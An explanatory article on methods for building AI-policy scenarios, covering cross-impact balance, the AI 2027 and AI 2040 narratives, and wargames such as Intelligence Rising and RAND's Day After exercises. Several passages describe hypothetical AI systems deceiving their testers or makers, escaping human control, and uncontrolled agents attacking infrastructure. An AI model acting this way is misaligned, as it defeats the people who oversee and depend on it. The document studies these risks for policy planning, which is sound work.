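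CFG looked at triplets as well as pairs, but checking every triplet would take more judgements than checking every full combination. Nine yes-or-no parameters have 512 combinations, but they form 84 triplets with eight sets of values each, which makes 672 judgements. It makes more sense to look for conflicts where they are likely, such as those among parameters that depend on the same limited supply of money, electricity or chips. Writing the scenario out year by year, as CFG did, exposes many of the remaining conflicts. For example, an author who has to explain who pays for the data centres in 2028 will notice if nobody in the scenario has the money.

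### Clustering expert ratings

The largest application to AI is by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, who worked at the US National Intelligence University. They used 14 parameters, including how abruptly capabilities rise, how widely the technology spreads, which region leads and how strong international governance is. Four of the parameters have four values and ten have three, so there are 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. (That makes 46 values in all, although the paper gives the number as 47.)

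Kilian and colleagues present their method as a variation on morphological analysis, but their survey participants rated each value on its own, for impact and for likelihood, and nobody judged whether pairs of values were compatible. The survey drew 42 sets of answers on impact and 79 on likelihood. Kilian and colleagues then scored each pair by averaging the ratings of its two values. For example, AGI was rated 0.74 for impact and 0.51 for likelihood, and a competitive takeoff, in which governments and companies openly race for advanced AI, was rated 0.50 and 0.55. The pair scored about 0.6 for impact and 0.53 for likelihood.

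After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, such as a value paired with itself, Kilian and colleagues had 1,120 pairs left. This number is puzzling, since 46 values form only 981 pairs across different parameters. They then applied k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a preset number of groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its group. They chose four groups, assigned each value to the group in which it scored highest, and wrote a scenario for each group.

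| Scenario | Takeoff | Spread of the technology | Arrival of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slow | Decentralised | After about 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | Moderate | Several competing powers | About 2042 to 2062 |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Unexpected, from networks of simple agents | Widely distributed | About 2042 to 2062 |
| Emergence | Fast | Centralised | Before about 2042 |

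The averaging is the weak point, because two incompatible values have no chance of occurring together but still get a score between their separate ratings. Even when two values are compatible, the chance of both can't be higher than the chance of the less likely one. Yet AGI with a competitive takeoff scored 0.53 for likelihood, while AGI alone scored 0.51. The algorithm then grouped pairs with similar scores, whether or not they could occur in the same world.

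As a result, the scenarios mostly form a scale from mild to severe. "Emergence" combines a fast takeoff, centralised control, an arms race, AI that seeks influence and arrival within 20 years. Each of these values had the highest impact rating for its parameter. The procedure is unlikely to produce a future that mixes severe and mild values, such as a fast takeoff under strong international governance, although a government's choice may matter most in such a future.

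Kilian and colleagues calculated correlations between the ratings and found, for example, that a fast takeoff was negatively correlated with a timeline of over 40 years. But they clustered the average scores, so Convergence Analysis seems too generous in crediting the method with using relationships between parameters to tell plausible combinations from implausible ones.

Convergence Analysis also warns that clusters of expert forecasts are only as predictive as the forecasts themselves. In 2022, for example, participants rated the likelihood of advanced AI arriving in 20 to 40 years at 66 out of 100, and in under 20 years at 42. Three of the four scenarios therefore put advanced AI after about 2042, but by early 2026 Metaculus users expected AGI around 2033. A planner who now expects early arrival can use only "Emergence", which also assumes an arms race and centralised control. The set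 has no scenario in which advanced AI arrives early and either many actors have it or governments cooperate.

### Cross-impact balance

Morphological analysis treats each pair of values as either allowed or forbidden, but most influences are a matter of degree. For example, rivalry between great powers makes a safety agreement harder to reach without ruling it out. *Cross-impact balance* accounts for this by having experts score how strongly each value of one parameter promotes or hinders each value of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that each possible value of a parameter receives from the scenario's values for the other parameters. The scenario is consistent only if, for every parameter, no alternative has a higher total than the value in the scenario. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out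 the mathematics.

In symbols, let *z* be a scenario and *zᵢ* the value of parameter *i* in it, and let *Cᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *l*) be the score for the influence of *zᵢ* on value *l* of parameter *j*. The support for value *l* of parameter *j* is

θⱼ(*l*) = Σ *Cᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *l*), summed over every parameter *i* other than *j*,

and the scenario is consistent if θⱼ(*zⱼ*) ≥ θⱼ(*l*) for every parameter *j* and every value *l* it could take.

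This example uses three of CFG's parameters and invented scores. Each number below is how strongly the value on the left supports a "yes" in the column. The support for "no" is the same number with the opposite sign.

| If this holds | Automated research | Escalating rivalry | Safety agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research: yes | – | +2 | +1 |
| Automated research: no | – | −2 | −1 |
| Escalating rivalry: yes | +2 | – | −2 |
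| Escalating rivalry: no | 0 | – | +2 |
| Safety agreement: yes | −3 | −1 | – |
| Safety agreement: no | +1 | +1 | – |

In the first row, automated research is assumed to alarm both governments, which intensifies the rivalry (+2) but also gives them a reason to negotiate (+1). The −3 in the fifth row reflects an agreement that restricts the most advanced models.

A combination is consistent if the total support for "yes" is positive for every "yes" value and negative for every "no" value. In the scenario with automated research, escalating rivalry and no agreement, automated research receives +2 from the rivalry and +1 from the lack of an agreement. Its total is +3, which supports "yes". Rivalry also receives +2 + 1 = +3. The agreement receives +1 − 2 = −1, which supports "no". All three results match the scenario's values, so the scenario is consistent. The next table shows the total after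 each value for all eight combinations.

| Automated research | Escalating rivalry | Safety agreement | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (+3) | Yes (+3) | No (−1) | Yes |
| Yes (−1) | Yes (+1) | Yes (−1) | No |
| Yes (+1) | No (+3) | No (+3) | No |
| Yes (−3) | No (+1) | Yes (+3) | No |
| No (+3) | Yes (−1) | No (−3) | No |
| No (−1) | Yes (−3) | Yes (−3) | No |
| No (+1) | No (−1) | No (+1) | No |
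| No (−3) | No (−3) | Yes (+1) | Yes |

Two scenarios remain: an arms race and a world in which an agreement holds back both automated research and rivalry. CFG's rule against rivalry without automated research would have removed only two of the eight combinations.

A combination that fails this test is still possible, but it is under pressure to change. When none of the three has happened, automated research and an agreement each have more support than their absence. If governments sign an agreement first, the result is the second consistent scenario. If automated research comes first and rivalry escalates before anyone signs, the result is the arms race. Weimer-Jehle describes several procedures that repeatedly switch unsupported values until the scenario stops changing or begins to repeat itself. A foreign ministry may learn more from the order of events than from the two end states. It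 should also keep the unstable starting point in its analysis, because the world could stay there for years, and those may be the years when the ministry can still act.

The results can depend on a single debatable score. Suppose another expert thinks that automated research would frighten governments into negotiating and raises its support for an agreement from +1 to +3. In the arms race, the support for an agreement is then +3 − 2 = +1, so "no agreement" is no longer the better-supported value and the arms race drops out of the set.

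In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) deal with this by attaching a confidence level to every score. They studied Germany's energy transition and used a language model to simulate the experts. Their 15 parameters, with three values each, give over 14 million combinations but require only 1,890 scores. They ran the analysis 10,000 times, each time drawing the scores at random around the panel's estimates, with a wider spread where confidence was low. An analyst can then report how often a scenario stays consistent, rather than only whether it is consistent. An analysis of this size needs a computer, and the University of Stuttgart group behind ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* maintains a program for it called ScenarioWizard.

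Cross-impact balance can reveal indirect effects that an analyst would miss by looking at one pair of factors at a time. Weimer-Jehle gives the example of five people who influence one another to different degrees and may each approve of a proposal, reject it or be indifferent. Of the 243 combinations of opinions, only two are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray, two of the five, hold the same opinion, although neither influences the other directly.

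Conditions that involve three parameters are still awkward, because the method adds up separate influences. It can handle a requirement that two things both be present. If each supports an outcome by +1 when present and by −2 when absent, one alone gives −1 and the two together give +2. But no set of scores for two separate parameters can express that rivalry escalates when exactly one of two powers has automated its research, and not when both or neither have. The analyst has to add a third parameter, such as "one side is ahead". Weimer-Jehle proves that, with enough additions like this, the method can represent any system with a finite number of states. Ross and Ross instead used a special rule to make fast permitting do more for power grid construction when public acceptance is high.

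They also warn that a scenario can pass the consistency test and still not make a coherent story. Its values may support each other well, while the whole is hard to justify as a course of events. They advise checking the storyline separately before using the scenario to inform a decision.

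## Writing one detailed story and testing policies inside it

A scenario can pass every consistency test without explaining how the world would get there. To fill this gap, the AI Futures Project writes a single future as a dated story in which each step follows from the last, then looks for policies that would fail inside it. This approach covers fewer possible futures. The project's latest story took up most of the team's time for a year, and no such story will come true exactly as written.

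### Writing forward from the present

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, described the method in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if all of it had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He wanted a story for which he knew of no equally detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible.

Most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it. Kokotajlo avoided this by writing forwards, asking at every stage what would really happen next. Several times he kept a development he found implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. An analyst who copies the method should mark these developments, because a policy that depends on one of them to succeed has been only weakly tested.

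Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played governments and companies, and on comments from over 100 people.

Writing events in sequence can reveal choices that depend on timing. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its model Agent-1 in early 2026 to speed up its research on algorithms by 50 percent. Agent-1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are now worth stealing, since they would speed up Chinese research by nearly as much. Chinese intelligence expects to succeed only once, because OpenBrain would tighten its security after a theft. China's leaders must therefore choose between stealing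 Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that may be too well protected to steal. A grid with the values "weak security" and "strong rivalry" would not show that choice, or that a visible plan to improve security could bring the theft forward.

### Numbers and branches

The authors attached quantitative forecasts to the story, including forecasts of when AI reaches key milestones and how fast it improves afterwards. A central quantity is the "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it, including the time that experiments take. The multiplier measures relative speed, so progress can still run out. If human researchers would reach the limits of a technique in five to ten years, researchers with a multiplier of 100 would reach them in 18 to 37 days. An author who writes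 "100" instead of "AI research explodes" has to address where progress stops.

For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, AI's own contribution to research changes those trends, and the forecast becomes much less certain. During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything. The authors thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. According to the project's *About Us* page, April 2027 is the last point in the story that feels close to a robust prediction, because governments may consider extreme measures after that. If a policy does well only in the later chapters, that is therefore weaker evidence that it would work.

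The story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, humanity loses control of AI and dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, the characters change course at a crucial moment and things turn out better. Branching at a decision helps compare strategies because everything before the split is the same, so any later difference should come from the decision. But the authors wrote the second branch to show a more hopeful outcome. That is closer to starting from an ending, which Kokotajlo had warned against in 2021, so the slowdown branch is weaker evidence that slowing down would work.

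Smaller teams can use the method too. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* describes a workshop where each participant wrote a five-stage story from the present to superintelligence, then reviewed others' stories in groups of three. Reviewers considered how their own forecasts would change if they saw a colleague's story come true up to a given stage. Of the 23 people who answered the feedback survey, nearly all thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion.

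### Scenario scrutiny

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) uses story-writing to test policy proposals. The analyst tries to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better, and notes where the story stops being plausible. The post lists six kinds of weakness this can reveal.

| Proposal | Where the story breaks | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Develop AGI democratically, with many nations | The proposer cannot describe what anyone would do | Empty appeal to shared values |
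| Retrain workers whom AGI replaces | AI soon does the new jobs as well | Bad analogy with earlier automation |
| Beat China to AGI | The winner has a year's lead and no plan for using it | Unexamined consequences |
| Sign an international safety agreement | The signatories look for ways to break it | Actors who ignore their incentives |
| Pause before AI outperforms the best programmers | Neither side can check that the other has paused | Inconsistency |
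| Make developers liable for harm | The law has no effect on the most dangerous decision | Missing the main problem |

The last proposal, strict liability, shows the whole procedure. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its AI causes even if it was careful. The post imagines Congress passing such a law in 2026 in the world of *AI 2027*, where it may prevent some risky public releases. By 2027 OpenBrain is internally using a system called Agent-4, which makes research 50 times faster, but the company isn't sure the system is aligned. DeepCent, a Chinese competitor, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but shutting it down would give DeepCent the lead.

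The story fails here because liability hardly affects that choice. Agent-4 has no outside customers who could sue, and if it took over, no court would be left to award damages.

Someone who favours liability can answer that the main danger is instead criminals using a public model to cause a disaster. The courts would still function afterwards, and a developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to restrict access beforehand. Liability passes the test in that story, and the two sides can now argue about which story is likelier. A supporter can also say that liability was only meant to help a little, as part of a larger package. The AI Futures Project accepts this answer too, but suggests that the supporter find a story in which the law does make a difference, then ask how likely that story is and how much they had to change their default picture of the future to reach it.

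The third column's "actors who ignore their incentives" is the easiest weakness to overlook in one's own story. To catch it, the project asks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what serves it best, given what the others are doing. A reader objected that President Trump's tariffs and export policies do not follow any national interest. Kokotajlo replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that he uses the question only as a sanity check. A plan may rely on a president acting irrationally, as long as its author explains why he is likely to do so in the way the plan requires.

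Passing the test is a minimum requirement. The project compares it to asking a building firm for a blueprint, which doesn't entitle the firm to the contract. A policy may also fail because the writer dislikes it or lacks imagination, so it is fairer to have a supporter write the story and an opponent look for flaws in it.

The ministry's licensing draft can be tested the same way. The case for licensing at once depended on its 14-point advantage over waiting if progress is fast and alignment is hard. To test that number, the ministry could write a story in which parliament passes the law in early 2027 and, a year later, inspectors refuse a licence for a model that deceives its testers. The developer then trains the model abroad, and the danger is as great as before. The ministry could extend the licence to cover sales, but that would not contain a system that escapes human control in another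 country. To justify the 14 points, the ministry would have to assume that larger countries copy its law. If it instead lowers the advantage to 4 points, and alignment is still as likely to be hard as easy, licensing at once is the better choice only when the chance of fast progress is above 67 percent, up from 25.

### From a failed pause to *AI 2040*

Finding a step in the story that wouldn't work can also improve a proposal. The pause in the table was the AI Futures Project's own idea. While drafting, the team noticed that a robust agreement between the US and China would need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. They added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" to an earlier part of the story. This changed the team's present priorities, because somebody would have to build the technology before diplomats could use it.

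The finished story, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A". It is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and did some of the writing for the new story, explains its rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would and tries to thwart the US when that serves its interests.

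The two governments agree to control all new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. The team estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, then assumes that China hides the rest and uses them to build military AI. It calculates that this secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the agreement must achieve its purpose within about that time. Alexander adds that arms control treaties tend to collapse, which is another reason not to wait fifty years. Readers of the full story can see that the 2040 date, which would look arbitrary in a summary, depends partly on the 98.5 percent estimate. A critic who thinks China could hide 5 percent can therefore argue for an earlier deadline.

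### Why a detailed story is improbable

Every added step lowers the probability of the whole story. If a story has steps *S*₁ to *S*ₙ, its probability is

P(*S*₁) × P(*S*₂ given *S*₁) × … × P(*S*ₙ given all the earlier steps).

If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of coming true (0.8¹⁰). With twenty such steps, the chance falls to about 1 percent. Even at 90 percent per step, a ten-step story has only about a 35 percent chance.

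Detail makes a story seem more likely, even though each added detail lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* warns about the simulation heuristic, a finding from psychology that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. Writers who have spent months on a story can imagine it very easily, so they are at least as exposed to the effect as their readers. A simple precaution is to write down a probability for the outcome before starting, then compare it with the estimate at the end. If the estimate has gone up, the writer should be able to name the argument that raised it.

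Kokotajlo accepts that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Collier (2026), he defends the method as a complement to ordinary forecasting. Even if the story doesn't come true, writing it out in full can show that a seemingly absurd future can be reached by reasonable steps, or reveal plot holes nobody can fix in one that seemed reasonable. People who mean different things by phrases like "fast takeoff" can also each point to a story to show what they mean.

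*AI 2027* also describes its date as the mode, the single most likely year. Kokotajlo later recalled that, at publication, his median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2030 or 2032. The mode can be well before the median when the remaining probability is spread over many later years. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, and a policy that works only if AGI arrives in 2027 has an 80 percent chance of being useless.

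That a story is the most likely one is therefore little reason to base a decision on it. Its value for the decision depends on how many of its steps the policy needs. If a law would help as long as three particular steps occur, and each has an 80 percent chance given the earlier ones, the relevant probability is 51 percent, even though the full ten-step story has only an 11 percent chance. The AI Futures Project concedes that a narrative doesn't show which details are essential or which ones its authors are confident about. *AI 2027* uses footnotes and expandable boxes to provide this information. An analyst with less time can list the steps the policy depends on and estimate the probability of each.

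### The record since 2021

*What 2026 looks like* made good predictions about technology. According to Collier, it correctly predicted that training runs would cost over $100 million by 2023 and that revenue would cover the cost. It also correctly predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before answering, and that there would be useful AI assistants in 2026.

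Kokotajlo's scenario placed US restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024 and AI's mastery of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that both happened in 2022. The chip shortage got worse instead of easing in 2024 as he had expected. He correctly predicted AI agents but was partly wrong about how developers would create them. He expected them to train language models on games, but they mostly used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. A regulator could have used his scenario to prepare for agents, but would have seen few early signs of them by watching games companies.

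The largest error in *What 2026 looks like* was its social forecast, in which AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into territories, each with its own political line and software. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically got propaganda wrong, although he thinks its real effect is hard to measure. This error matters more than the errors of timing for testing policies, because a policy test depends on how governments, companies and voters respond to the technology.

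*AI 2027* has had less time to be tested. The AI Futures Project graded the story's predictions for 2025 in February 2026, and its list of posts shows further updates to its timelines in April and August. The August estimate was that progress is running at 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace. If that held from publication onwards, the events the story places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. In the story, AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 1.5 in early 2026 and by 3 by January 2027, whereas Lifland and colleagues put the real speed-up at 1.7 in November 2026. The comparison is rough, since the story's multiplier covers only algorithms, but it suggests that AI is speeding up AI research as the story describes, though perhaps somewhat later.

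That leaves the later chapters, in which governments intervene and AI systems may deceive their makers, almost untested. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* includes more technological transitions than his earlier story and should be harder to get right.

### Objections to relying on one story

The policy researcher Séb Krier argues that it isn't hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. He adds that a story blends description, prediction and recommendation, and that the detail can make it seem more coherent than it is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that Plan A will obviously never happen exactly as written, and that the value lies in the planning. This is a fair defence of writing the story, but it doesn't help a reader decide which parts to believe.

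Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of *AI 2040*, makes a similar point. He calls the story an optimistic forecast and finds it hard to tell which events are goals and which are there for realism, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Co-author Thomas Larsen has pointed to a supplement that separates the two. Analysts would do better to mark the difference in the story itself, since many readers won't open a supplement.

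The most damaging objection is to the assumption that America chooses well. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a stress test cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. A president can't rebuild the AI industry alone, because Congress, the courts and private owners all have a say. Friedman also sees a conflict within the bargain. Plan A attracts China by offering it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to reject. But if the US kept a decisive lead, Beijing would see the deal as containment.

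Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that their own analysis puts the chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years at 48 percent. If the first range covers only adoption, the chance that the two governments adopt the plan and keep it intact for a decade is about 2 to 8 percent. The plan may still be worth recommending, since advocates may be able to raise those odds and the alternatives may be worse. Marius Hobbhahn, whom Mowshowitz quotes, first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, then decided that the plan was the best available for a very hard problem. But a government considering Plan A also needs to know what it would be left with if the agreement failed in year four.

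Other critics expect the plan to fail at different points. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would monitor computing power but gives no procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap, because in the story both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities together, and they could easily disagree about when. A commenter in a discussion of *AI 2040* argues that researchers could discover an algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI would run on modest hardware, outside the monitored data centres. The authors answer that the plan also slows algorithmic progress. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute praises the story's concreteness but expects the plan to fail later, when humans and AI systems working together on alignment settle on wrong answers. Critics could make such specific objections only because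 the authors had committed to a sequence of events.

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* names anchoring on one story as perhaps the biggest risk of the method and recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds. The project has offered $2,500 for high-quality alternatives to *AI 2027*, and *AI 2040* sketches four alternatives to its Plan A, ranging from sabotaging Chinese AI projects to shutting down development altogether. Kokotajlo says he wrote these in less detail and let them trail off without a definite outcome. As a result, Plan A has received far more scrutiny than the alternatives, and readers can't tell from the stories alone whether it would do better than a shutdown plan worked out with the same care.

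## Generating scenarios through role-play and tabletop exercises

In a role-play or tabletop exercise, several players decide how governments and companies react, whereas in a story like *AI 2040* the writer makes all those decisions. One player might run the US government and another a Chinese technology company, and the scenario develops from how they respond to each other. The AI Futures Project used such exercises in preparing *AI 2027*.

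Thomas Schelling, an economist who designed wargames, argued that even the most imaginative analyst can't list the things that would never occur to them. Opponents in a game may think of some of them. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game designer Yuna Wong describes players who must divide their resources while "living adversaries" plan their own strategies.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. Strong safety work often failed to secure a good outcome in the game because a state that was losing the race started a conflict. It attacked to stop the leader from permanently imposing its values on the world, even when the leader's AI was safe. An analyst filling in a grid would probably mark "fast progress, easy alignment"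 as a good outcome and miss this risk.

### Running a session

The organisers begin by fixing a date and a situation. RAND sets its "Day After" tabletop exercises 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that anything the scenario doesn't mention is the same as today, so they need no preparation. Under the ministry's second draft, it pays inspectors now and asks parliament for licensing powers later. To test that draft, it could open the game in 2028, on the day the inspectors find that a new model deceives its testers.

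Each player then receives a role and some aims, which may be private. The ministry's game needs a minister, a party leader facing an election, a domestic developer who wants to launch before a foreign competitor, and a neighbouring government hoping to lure that developer away. According to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), the facilitator, who runs the game, spent 15 to 30 minutes with each player before early, unstructured versions of Intelligence Rising to develop the role.

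The wording of a player's aim can decide the result of an exercise. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a wargame in which language models played two nuclear powers with a border dispute. Both sides avoided war until the designers told one of them to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and that side then used nuclear weapons. The designers ran each version only a few times, but anyone who gives the ministry's developer the aim "launch first at any cost" should expect a reckless launch and learn little from it.

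In Intelligence Rising, each team picks up to two policy actions per turn and divides its research effort among AI projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep either decision secret. The limit of two actions forces a government to neglect something, as real governments do. In RAND's exercises, all the players usually belong to one government and discuss what to advise its leader, and the organisers make the crisis worse between turns. This format brings out disagreements among officials, but it can't produce an unexpected move by an adversary, because the adversary's moves are scripted.

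A role-play exercise needs a way to decide what happens when players act. In Intelligence Rising, each team has scores for its budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. These scores affect whether an action succeeds, and dice decide some outcomes. The facilitator decides the outcome of actions that the rules don't cover. In the ministry's game, the facilitator might judge that parliament has a one in three chance of passing the licensing power this turn, then roll a die and count a 1 or a 2 as success. If the facilitator announces the odds before rolling, players can dispute them.

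Suppose the developer now offers to build a data centre in the party leader's home region, and the leader delays the vote until after the election. By then the model is on sale. In the debrief, the players work backwards from this failure, a method RAND calls backcasting. They propose that parliament pass the licensing power now but let it take effect only when the inspectors report a defined danger. The ministry can then score this third draft alongside its original two.

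The last step is coding, in which analysts turn notes from several sessions into findings. RAND's analysts look for the judgements the players' advice depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the prepared plans ("playbooks") they needed. For RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026), notetakers filled in a standard template for 26 games, an AI tool synthesised the findings, and staff reviewed them. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, report that such tools can be poor at recognising which player decisions mattered. In their game at the US Naval War College, which had over 700 participants, they kept the AI system's findings separate from the human analysts' and then compared the two. This is safer than having staff review the AI's findings, because a reviewer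 checking a finished draft will notice a false statement more easily than a missing one.

### Racing to advanced AI in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began in 2017 as free-form role-play and gained fixed rules in 2019. Four teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

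Companies raced each other in almost every game where research was public, and governments usually joined the race by backing their own companies. Late in the game, the side that was behind often stole the leader's research or attacked. The parties agreed to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games. When the facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, at least one usually defected.

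No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost all games and many players knew the risks well. Games went better when players paused earlier, before anyone had reached AGI, and used the time to check that their systems were safe. Although this evidence comes from a game, a government that relies on developers to stop at the last moment should take it seriously.

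Not every recurring outcome deserves the same weight, because some come from the players and others from the rules.

| Recurring outcome | How it came about |
|---|---|
| Nobody delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns | Players decided, with the alternative in front of them |
| Parties broke agreements to slow down | Players decided in secret, knowing how hard it would be to cheat |
| Governments acted too late | Players were slow, but the designers had also made companies race ahead unless governments acted early |
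| China nationalised AI companies more easily than the US | Facilitators made the American team overcome opposition in Congress or legal challenges |
| US elections disrupted long-term plans | The rules called an election every two turns, dice helped decide it, and players then chose how the new president behaved |

The broken agreements are evidence of how people behave under competitive pressure. The ease of nationalisation in China is mainly an assumption the facilitators put into the game. It may well be correct, but seeing it in many games doesn't make it more likely to be correct.

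These patterns are also thinly documented. Facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest, the findings depend largely on the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They listed patterns independently before grouping them, which helps, but they had already been exchanging lessons for years. Phrases such as "most games" and "quite a few games" reflect their impressions rather than counts.

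The players' portrayals need similar caution, because most players came from Europe and the United States, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that players who portray an actor confidently may not do so accurately. China usually seemed more predictable than the United States and at least as careful about safety, and the facilitators grew more accepting of the idea that China might win the race. The portrayals of China therefore reflect how Western players with an interest in AI imagine the Chinese government.

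Players often objected to a scenario in which a single company became rich enough to take control of the future. The game also had no team for a startup, although startups such as OpenAI went on to lead the field. A planner who collects scenarios from games should therefore keep a separate list of futures that players refused to believe in or that no team could bring about.

### Crises that test a government's response

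RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of "Day After" simulations, usually with 10 to 16 people for two hours. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten of them, with 119 participants including senior officials and technical experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

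The participants' advice depended on a few judgements on which they disagreed, including whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or transforms them, and whether governments achieve more by restricting AI models or by pursuing the people who might misuse them. These disagreements are therefore good candidates for strategic parameters. The participants' top priority, better biological surveillance and early warning, should help whichever answers are right, because an outbreak needs to be detected whatever AI contributed to it. But the format doesn't require players to give up one capability to pay for another, so a finance ministry would still need to compare the costs.

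An earlier set of four exercises shows more clearly how the right strategy can depend on one unknown fact. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had escaped human control, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. These responses conflict, because the US could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it.

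In the second turn, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. They had already found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government can adopt those measures now. It can also fund ways to trace such attacks quickly, which would be especially valuable here because the remaining options are mutually exclusive.

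In tabletop exercises run by RAND Europe, the second turn took away a tool that players had relied on in the first. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had publicly funded. Acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake, but the government had some leverage over it. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download, and the government lost that leverage.

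The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds beforehand. The ministry's dormant licensing power would also need a threshold, or the debate over whether to activate it could last as long as the debate over passing it. A licence for training models at home would not cover a foreign model that people have already downloaded, such as FlowGPT's competitor.

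### Choosing a format for the purpose

An analyst who wants new scenarios needs a game that gives opposing teams plenty of freedom. Intelligence Rising and the game described in RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) both do this. The RAND game explores how national leaders might develop and deploy AGI. One session can be enough to produce a scenario, because a sequence of events only has to be plausible to be worth adding to the set. The analyst can then write it up and check it for contradictions like any other scenario.

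To test a plan, organisers should run the same crisis several times with the plan and several times without it, using similar players. Smith and colleagues intend to do something close to this in later runs, in which players might be able to trace the attack quickly or might receive draft playbooks to criticise. Their first four runs could not provide this comparison because the team adjusted the scenario between sessions and the groups differed greatly. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the last session. The session before it had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

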